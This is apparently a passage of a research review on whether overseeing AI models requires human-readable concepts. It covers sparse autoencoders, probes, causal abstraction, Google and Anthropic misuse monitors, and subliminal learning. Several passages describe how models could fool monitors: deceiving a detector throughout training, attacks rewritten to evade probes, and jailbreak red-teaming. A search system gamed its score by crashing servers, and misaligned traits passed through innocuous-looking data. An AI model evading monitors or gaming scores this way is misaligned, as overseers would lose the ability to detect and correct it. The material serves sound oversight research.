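Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Researchers have eventually been able to explain nearly every surprising result of a calculation in mathematics or physics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. Christiano thinks neural networks are more complex than other computations but not different in kind, and that the first bet is very likely right.

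The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. Mathematicians have found thousands of patterns by hand and usually managed to explain them by hand too. Developers now find far more complex behaviour using gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a model's weights during training, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can also find the explanations. Christiano considers this bet much riskier than the first and puts its chances below 50%.

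He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. He also gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work mainly as a backup for that case.

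The 432-parameter model is a reason for caution about the second bet, because Christiano mentions models with trillions of parameters, which are billions of times larger. Although ARC analyzed the small models largely by hand and plans to automate the search, the automated methods it has published so far work well only on networks without learned structure, so the second bet remains largely untested.

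If the second bet fails, that won't make the human-concept claim more likely. If people could fully explain a large model in terms they understand, they could presumably write that explanation in a formal language for an algorithm to use. So if no complete explanation can be found even when nobody has to read it, no complete human-readable explanation can be found either. Partial explanations in human terms might still be available and useful, and an overseer might have to make do with them. That would be a practical reason to keep human concepts, but it wouldn't mean that oversight requires them in principle.

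### Someone has to define the failure

A mechanistic estimator can only estimate a quantity that someone has defined. The proofs of Gross and colleagues need a formal measure of performance, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write one for "catastrophic". ARC proposes to use a detector made of language models instead, and acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector returns 1 would then understate the risk of catastrophe.

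The overseer must also specify the inputs, because a failure rate depends on which inputs it covers. Wu and colleagues expect their approach to suit board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, where one can describe the inputs exactly. They list real data, which has no such description, as an unsolved problem.

ARC's programme uses human concepts to define failure, even if none appear in the explanation. "Catastrophic" describes a model's effects on the world, not its internals, so it is not an interpretability concept. People can insist on choosing what counts as a catastrophe without insisting on being able to read the network. This leaves open whether they would also need to check the verdict.

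ARC proposes to handle imperfect detectors by checking whether they return 0 for an unusual reason. It would first explain why the detector normally returns 0 on the training data. If the detector later returned 0 for some other reason, the system would treat the input as suspicious, and developers would train the model to avoid such cases too. Nobody would have to understand either reason. But this requires a detector good enough that a model can fool it only deliberately, and training data on which the model is not already doing so. If the model had deceived the detector throughout training, deception would be the normal reason for a 0, and the method would not flag it.

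## Measurements of whether features and circuits belong to the model

Suppose researchers report that a model has a feature for French text. The model may use this feature in its computation, in which case any overseer who wants to predict or change the model's behaviour has a reason to keep track of it, in whatever terms suit them. But the feature may instead be a product of the researchers' tool, as a constellation is a product of which stars people choose to connect. An overseer with a different tool could then ignore it without losing anything.

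Experiments can help show whether a feature or circuit belongs to the model. If it does, other researchers should be able to find it again, and it should be absent from a network that has learned nothing. These tests don't measure whether people can understand the structure, so evidence that a feature belongs to the model supports the claim that oversight requires human-understandable concepts only if people can also understand the feature.

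### Would another analyst find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had a dictionary of 32,768 entries, and both received the same text in the same order. They differed only in their seed, which a computer uses to generate the random numbers that training starts from.

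The order of the entries is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each entry in one dictionary with exactly one in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each entry has one list of numbers for detecting its feature and another for writing the feature back into the reconstruction. They counted an entry as shared if the algorithm chose the same partner using either list, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions). Only 42% of the entries were shared. When they compared nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the shared portion fell to 30% in dictionaries with 131,000 entries.

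Many of the unshared entries were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell quite accurately where the entry was active. Its similarity to the entry it was paired with in the other dictionary was about 0.1. Researchers who had trained only the second dictionary would probably not have found it.

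The overlap is still far larger than chance would produce. This layer's activations have 768 dimensions, and even the best match among 32,768 random directions would usually have a similarity of only about 0.15. Something other than the seed must cause the shared entries, though it could be the text rather than anything the model learned from it.

Overlap also depends on the analyst's settings. It increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Some older designs gave more stable results. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used these designs with smaller dictionaries found over 90% of entries in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

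An overseer could use a small dictionary to get a more stable list, but would then miss information that a larger one captures. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 Small. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reconstructed the activations better. An entry that improved reconstruction had probably supplied missing information, while one that worsened it had probably duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

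Larger dictionaries have a different problem, as many of their entries combine simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the directions of the 49,152 entries in one dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check such breakdowns, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked which of five entries they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdowns were far from complete.

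These results show that the way activations are divided into features depends partly on the analyst, but they don't show that the features are invented. Two dictionaries can divide up the same activations differently and both be accurate, just as a road map and a geological map of the same country can. Researchers make sparse autoencoders use few entries at a time partly because short lists are easier to read. This matters less to an overseer with a larger memory, so it might divide up the same model quite differently.

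### The strong feature hypothesis

In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questioned what he called the strong feature hypothesis, the view that there is a definite list of basic features and that everything a network does consists of operations on them. The weak version is only that networks represent some properties as directions. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. This plan assumes that a unique list exists.

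Smith objects that evidence for the weak version doesn't establish the strong one. Leask and colleagues give a simple example, which they credit to him, of a network that represents objects in three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, describes every object with two active entries. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active entry per object. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the penalty on active entries favours the second, although it doesn't show that a blue square and a blue circle share a colour. Finding nine readable entries therefore wouldn't show that the network has nine basic features.

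A network may also have a tendency without having any feature for it. Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The program had no such rule, and the tendency came from how its rules worked together. An overseer with a complete list of what the program represented would not find this tendency on it.

A more capable overseer that relied on a list of features would have the same problem. It would need another kind of abstraction to describe how the parts interact. Smith's argument therefore counts against features as a complete vocabulary for any overseer, human or not, but it doesn't count against the abstraction claim.

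### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

A feature that a network acquired in training should not appear in a copy with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For one random version, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. As a control, they ran the trained model with random numbers in place of words, using new numbers each time a word appeared.

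They trained sparse autoencoders on every version and drew 100 entries from each dictionary. A language model wrote a description of each entry. It then received text with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. With a good description, it should usually be correct.

The trained and random versions of the largest model scored about the same, though the gap was wider for small models. The control scored near chance. A high score therefore doesn't show that an entry corresponds to anything the network has learned.

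The likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure. Most words are rare, and a network with random weights can preserve the difference between "percent" and "often" without having learned anything about either. A sparse autoencoder can then find a feature for "percent" with a label anyone can understand, even though the feature reflects the text rather than anything the model learned in training.

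Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words each entry responded to. In random networks, entries tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. In trained networks, they responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect if the network was building up more abstract properties. Other researchers had found that sparse autoencoders recover much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. So training does add structure, but the readability of individual labels is a poor way to detect it. An overseer that cared only about what the model had learned would have reason to discard many of the entries that people find easiest to read.

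### Testing whether a network carries out an algorithm

Researchers can also test a description of a network by changing the network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of such tests, partly to keep the field from accepting plausible explanations that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

Take a network that receives four items and has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. For AABB the answer is yes, and for ACBB it is no. A natural algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (call this L), then whether the second pair matches (R), and answers yes if L and R are the same. To test whether the network works this way, researchers

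1. choose the part of the network's activations that is supposed to hold L,
2. run the algorithm and the network on AABB, where L and R are both "yes",
3. run both on ACBB, where L is "no",
4. copy the value of L from the second run into the first, in the algorithm and in the network, and
5. compare the answers.

The algorithm now has "no" for L and "yes" for R, so it answers no. If the network also answers no, it has behaved as the algorithm predicts. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the share on which the two agree, called interchange-intervention accuracy.

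L may not have its own neurons, so researchers first convert the activations into a new set of numbers with a reversible function called the alignment map. They then swap some of the new numbers and convert everything back. They usually train the map to make the swaps succeed and require it to be linear. In practice, this means the map can rotate or reflect the space of activations but not bend it.

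*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test is uninformative without such a restriction. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that gives the same answers as a network can be made to fit that network perfectly. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that the network can still reach every possible output from every layer. A complicated enough map can then identify the whole input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and set new activations that make the network output the required answer. All the reasoning happens in the map, as it does in the GPT-4-sized probe in Goedecke's example.

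Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned. With their most complex map, a network with random weights agreed with the algorithm over 80% of the time on the task with two pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. They then tested language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, models with random weights agreed with this algorithm 100% of the time, though they could not do the task.

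Linear maps were more informative. As one language model learned the task, its agreement with the algorithm under a linear map rose roughly in step with its accuracy. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

### Which maps should a non-human overseer accept?

One reason to prefer linear maps comes from how networks are built. Each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so the next layer can immediately use information that lies along a direction. Information that takes a long calculation to extract may be present without the network being able to use it. On this argument, the map should be no more powerful than the part of the network that reads the activations, whoever the overseer is. A direction is also easy for people to describe and change, but this is a weaker reason to prefer linear maps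 because it wouldn't apply to an AI overseer.

This limit doesn't always require a linear map, because later layers include nonlinear steps. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. An overseer that considered only directions would miss those concepts.

The map should also work on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the agreement was low, evidently because the map had learned those names instead of a general mechanism. An overseer has good reason to reject such a map, however well it fits the original examples. Passing this test isn't always enough, because some maps for random networks also worked on new examples of the kind they had been trained on.

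Researchers could detect these maps by testing them on a copy of the network with random weights. If a map fits the untrained copy as well as the trained network, its success can't be evidence of anything the network learned. Researchers can also count the map's length as part of the explanation, as Dennett did with his codebook. Similar methods exist for probes, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth. They recommend deciding case by case.

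These restrictions rule out arbitrary stories about a network, but they don't confine an overseer to human concepts, because none of them requires that a person be able to follow the map. A nonlinear map with a million parameters might generalise to new inputs, fail when applied to random networks and be far shorter than the model. It would then be a legitimate abstraction, even though people couldn't read it.

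### Structure that different networks share

Different networks sometimes learn similar representations, which is a reason to think that those representations come from the task or the world and not from the analyst. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this. It proposes that as networks become more capable, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even if one learned from pictures and another from text.

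To test this, the researchers took captioned pictures and counted how many of a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

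Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate between the sentence representations of different text models without any matching pairs to learn from. This would hardly be possible if the models had nothing in common. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that some common similarity measures rise with network size even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

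An AI overseer trained on similar data would probably share some of this structure. However, two networks can both represent wolves as similar to dogs without having the same features, so the results don't establish that an overseer would use the features in any particular dictionary. The networks in these studies also learned from pictures people took and text people wrote, so their similarities may reflect human interests as well as the world.

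Networks trained on the same task can also share one level of structure and differ at the next. The clock and pizza methods for modular addition both place numbers on circles. The clock method adds the two angles. The pizza method, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues described in 2023, starts from the midpoint between the two points. Its horizontal coordinate is

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

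and the vertical one is the same except that sines replace the cosines of wa, wb and w(a + b)/2. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, like a cut through a pizza. The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) determines how far from the centre it lies. When a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, this factor is close to zero and the midpoint reveals very little about the sum, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

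The clock method has no such weak spot, so an overseer who knew only that the network used circles could not tell which inputs were most likely to cause errors. Zhong and colleagues found that the network's design influenced which method it learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended towards the clock, and those with attention held constant tended towards the pizza. The method is therefore a property of the particular network. An overseer who wants to predict the network's mistakes has a reason to find out which method it uses, and in this case people can understand both.

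### What a model can put into words

Some of a language model's internal structure corresponds to words, and experiments show that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that Anthropic's Claude models are able to report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change to the activations h in one layer affects the activations in the final layer, at the same point in the text or later. It averages this effect over a thousand texts:

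J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying the model's output matrix by J gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The more strongly the activations point along the direction for "spider", the more they dispose the model to say "spider" at some point. The averaging removes effects that occur in only one context.

The lens can find words that do not appear in the text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens found "spider" in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6.

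Such a swap might work equally well with any representation of a spider. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the lens and split each into two parts, a combination of a few word directions and the remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance when the model had to pick an item and name it, and about 10–15% in two-step questions like the one about the spider. They then swapped each part separately.

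| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Only the word part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Only the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Only the remainder, with the relevant word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The small word part had most of the effect, so an overseer that ranked parts of a model by how much variance they explain would have prioritized the wrong part.

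One result didn't depend on the lens. The researchers inserted a mixture of two countries, such as 60% of one country's input numbers and 40% of the other's, in the middle of an ordinary sentence. In the first third of the layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture. After that, they switched sharply to one country or the other. Meaningful words also began to appear in the lens at roughly this point, so the boundary seems to belong to the model and not just to the method.

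Of the measurements here, these best support the idea that human concepts match a model's own structure. They are also useful for oversight. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and removing the directions for those words could bring out malicious tendencies that the model had not shown. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The evidence comes mostly from one company's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

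Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on these words. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke its lines in about the right place, though no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared, and changing it changed the answer.

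An overseer who read only the model's words would not have learned how it determines where to break a line. The model used that information in a form it could not readily report. The same might be true of a harmful behaviour that a model had repeated often enough in training.

People may be able to understand a representation even if the model can't put it into words. Many of the features outside the word directions deal with grammar and bookkeeping, and a line's length is an ordinary concept. The lens also doesn't estimate how many alien concepts a model has, because it identifies only directions that correspond to entries in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it misses many concepts that take more than one entry to name, and it would also miss any concept that has no name.

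### Do concepts become clearer and then stranger?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports Olah's conjecture about how a model's legibility changes with its ability. Hubinger wrote the post after long discussions with Olah, one of the founders of this kind of research, but warned that it was his own interpretation. On this conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones are harder because they have only confused versions of the concepts they need. As models approach human ability, their concepts would become crisp and recognisable to people. Beyond human ability, the concepts would become increasingly alien.

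If this is right, the human-concept claim might look true for years and then fail. Success with models about as capable as humans would be poor evidence about more capable models, which people would most need help overseeing.

The most direct test of the rising part of the curve used vision models. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that activated a unit in a network strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. In more than 130,000 responses covering nine networks, participants did no better with larger networks or with networks trained on more data. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, the older image classifier in which Olah's group had found curve detectors. Since the newer networks classify images much more accurately, this is evidence against the idea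 that units generally become clearer as networks improve. But the study tested mostly single units, and clear concepts could be spread over many units.

The evidence from language models is more ambiguous. Swapping the unspoken intermediate concept in two-step questions worked in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Concepts may become crisper up to a point, or the larger models may only line up better with single words. Scores for automatic descriptions also rise with model size, but Heap and colleagues found the same rise in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so an overseer can't treat higher scores alone as evidence that concepts become clearer with scale.

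Alien concepts are harder to measure. Methods that score automatic descriptions give a low score to a feature that nobody can describe, whether the feature is meaningless or the describer can't understand it, so low scores can't show that a model has alien concepts.

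## Tests of readable features against unreadable detectors

Researchers can compare two oversight tools by giving them the same task and counting their mistakes, without first settling which features belong to a model. In most comparisons, one tool is a sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary entries people can label, and the other is a probe, a list of several thousand numbers that nobody can read. If oversight depended on features humans can understand, the sparse autoencoder should make no more mistakes than the probe.

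### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of this kind in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, had a harmful purpose. They collected harmful requests and harmless instructions. To make the two harder to tell apart, they added jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) to some harmful prompts and put harmful text inside innocent requests, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

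The team expected readable features to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe can pick up any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, including irrelevant ones such as punctuation. They thought a detector limited to a few dictionary entries would have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence.

Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using a single dictionary entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

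Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. A probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than a probe trained on the activations themselves. The problem may also arise because harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few basic concepts, or because the autoencoder's dictionary represents misleading patterns as cleanly as relevant ones. The experiment can't separate these causes, so it is stronger evidence against current sparse autoencoders than against human-legible features in general.

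The autoencoder did help the team prepare the data. Its feature for question marks separated the two groups very well, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the probe would presumably have learned the same irrelevant patterns and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

An overseer may worry more about deception by the model than about harmful requests from users. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the two kinds of detector on deceptive behaviour and also found that linear probes did better.

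### More than a hundred detection tasks

A result from one task might not hold for others. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as recognising whether an athlete plays basketball, a tweet is happy or a headline appeared on a front page.

For each task, the researchers trained detectors with five ordinary methods, from a standard linear probe to a small neural network. They chose the detector that did best on one set of examples and measured its performance on another. Then they added detectors based on sparse autoencoders and repeated the process. Comparing the two results shows what a practitioner would gain from the added detectors, because a practitioner also has to choose a detector before seeing how it performs on new examples.

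With plenty of data, the procedure chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Readable features gave no meaningful average gain when data was poor, where the researchers had expected them to help more. These tests included training sets with as few as two examples and sets in which only 5% of the examples belonged to one class. In a direct comparison, one autoencoder-based detector did no better than a linear probe when up to half the training examples had random errors in their labels.

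A readable label can mislead an overseer. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the autoencoder had an entry labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms. The entry scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. An overseer who trusted the label would have expected the entry to work in both languages. In another task, the entry that best recognised places in Italy was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

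The results of these comparisons also depend on how much effort goes into the alternative. When both tools used only the activations at the last word of a prompt, the autoencoder won 2.2% of the time. When the autoencoder could use the whole prompt and the probe could not, the autoencoder won 19.6% of the time. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the probe use the whole prompt too, and the autoencoder's win rate fell to 8.7%.

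Other researchers have since reported better results for sparse autoencoders. Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that these autoencoders are good for steering a model (changing its activations to change its output) if one selects the right entries. Others found them competitive after accounting for cost. These results make the tool harder to dismiss, but they don't show that readable features are necessary.

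### Where a probe gets its concept

The simplest probe multiplies a list of activations h by a list of weights w and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. No one has to know what the weights mean. But someone has to decide what counts as harmful before training starts, because training sets the weights so that examples labelled "harmful" score high and those labelled "harmless" score low. The probe therefore detects a human concept using weights that people can't read.

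As in ARC's programme, the human concept describes what the overseer wants to know, but it needn't describe how the model works. A probe's direction may combine many things the model represents, none of which corresponds to harmful intent on its own.

An AI overseer, instead of people, could label the examples using a concept that only it understands, and training would work the same way. But people then wouldn't know what the alarm meant and couldn't check the labels. Human concepts are needed here because people want to use the verdict, which supports the human-check claim more than the human-concept claim.

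### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Probes are seriously limited as oversight tools because they only detect what somebody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results for sparse autoencoders all come from tasks in which researchers specify the concept beforehand. In other tasks, researchers are looking for the concept. For example, they may want to know what makes people click on a headline, without having any particular property in mind.

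Movva and colleagues studied this question in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts.
2. They selected the dictionary entries that best predicted the number of clicks.
3. They had a language model describe what each selected entry responds to.
4. They tested each description as a hypothesis about headlines.

This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older text analysis methods, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. An unreliable entry also matters less here than in detection, because researchers can label the headlines directly for the property it suggests and ignore the autoencoder.

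The same approach can be used for oversight. Movva and colleagues applied it to data in which people had compared pairs of answers from a language model. Developers train models on such data. They found that people in the dataset often preferred toxic answers. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used closely related tools to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end that line. They then changed the model's activations in further experiments, which confirmed that it had planned the rhyme.

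A probe for "rabbit" could also have found the plan, but only if someone had thought to look for "rabbit" at that point. A feature dictionary lets an overseer check many candidate concepts at once.

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it is the answer. The concept may be familiar, as "surprise" and "rabbit" are. Their examples show that human-legible features can help people search, but they provide little evidence about concepts that people don't have. The method also tends to favour familiar concepts, because a language model has to put each dictionary entry into words. An AI overseer might search an unlabelled dictionary and find patterns that this method would discard.

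The size of the advantage is also unclear. Kantamneni and colleagues used a dictionary entry to discover that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled (25% of them, by majority vote of three language models). But they made the same discovery with an ordinary linear probe, by looking at the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels. They could also find irrelevant patterns by running a probe over a large collection of text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

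### What developers deploy

Google and Anthropic have both published accounts of probes that monitor their models for misuse. Speed and cost matter a great deal because a monitor has to examine every request. Having a second language model read everything could double the cost of the service. A probe costs almost nothing to run because it uses activations that the first model has already computed.

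Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts chose and labelled many of the examples. The examples included harmless requests that look suspicious, such as one to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe scores every word or word fragment and averages the scores. If a prompt contains a million fragments of ordinary computer code and one harmful sentence, the sentence barely affects the average. The researchers' preferred design slides a window of ten fragments along the prompt, calculates a weighted average of the scores in each window, and reports the highest average.

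| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten to avoid detection, missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Probe designed by an AI system | 0.1% | 4.76% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

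The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The paper states that one of its probes outperforms every language model tested, but its detailed results show Gemini 2.5 Flash with the lowest error. The differences in error between the best detectors are small compared with the uncertainty, but the probes are over 10,000 times cheaper than the language model.

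Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. The preferred probe would catch about 91 of them, if they were short and undisguised, but would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes those with intermediate scores to the language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error overlapped.

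The AI-designed probe came from AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites a program with a language model and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs. Late in the search, it added comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" that the researchers found hard to understand, probably because one of their prompts had asked for crazy ideas. They could still measure how well the design worked, but measurements need checking too. In a related search for jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve began to produce prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. The researchers had to notice this and change the scoring.

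Google has since used what the team learned to put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

Anthropic's system looks for requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how human concepts enter the system through rules that people wrote about what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic used the rules to generate training examples, trained a language model on those examples, and then trained a probe to imitate that model's outputs.

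The probe reads activations from all layers while Claude writes its answer. Training it is difficult because the label applies to the whole exchange, and the first half of a harmful answer may be harmless. The researchers gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it wasn't penalised for treating a harmless beginning as harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens (word fragments) so that a single odd value wouldn't raise an alarm.

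If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language model score

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for closer examination, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version in which a language model checked every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computation is roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

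People spent about 1,700 hours making some 198,000 attempts to get past the defences. They found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions. One discovery is not enough to estimate the risk precisely, but the rate of such discoveries was the lowest among the systems Anthropic compared.

The probe and the language model also made different mistakes. Their scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less closely than the scores of two language models, which is why combining the probe with a language model helped so much. The probe evidently uses information that a reader of the text misses. Anthropic compares this information to Claude's gut intuitions, but the system uses only the probe's score and can do so without anyone knowing what the score reflects.

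Neither company describes using an explanation of the model's internals to decide whether to block a request. People judge the probes by their error rates on labelled examples. This is good evidence that some routine oversight does not need readable features. But both systems look for misuse by people, which experts can recognise in text. An overseer looking for deception by the model may have no reliable labels.

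### Behaviour passed on through meaningless numbers

Human concepts can also be inadequate for inspecting a model's training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student can acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait.

The main experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, used a language model with a preference for owls as the teacher. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers, removed anything that referred to the trait, and trained the student on the number lists alone. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students named owls as their favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with about 12%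 before this training.

According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, the effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student are the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Students of a misaligned teacher, one that had learned to behave harmfully, also produced harmful answers, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

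A person reading these lists would see nothing wrong with them. The numbers may influence a student only because its weights resemble the teacher's, not because they contain a concept alien to humans. If any sufficiently intelligent reader could decode a message in them, it would be odd for the effect to depend so much on whether the two models are the same. A more capable overseer who read the data without access to the model might also find nothing wrong.

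An overseer with access to the model could train a copy on the data and compare its behaviour before and after. The overseer wouldn't need to understand the numbers, but would have to ask about the right trait. Few people would think to ask about owls, and a harmful trait might appear only in situations that nobody tested. A tool that listed which features had changed inside the student could narrow the search. The traits in these experiments are easy to understand once found, so readable features might well be enough for this. The researchers recommend monitoring models' internal mechanisms as part of more rigorous safety testing.

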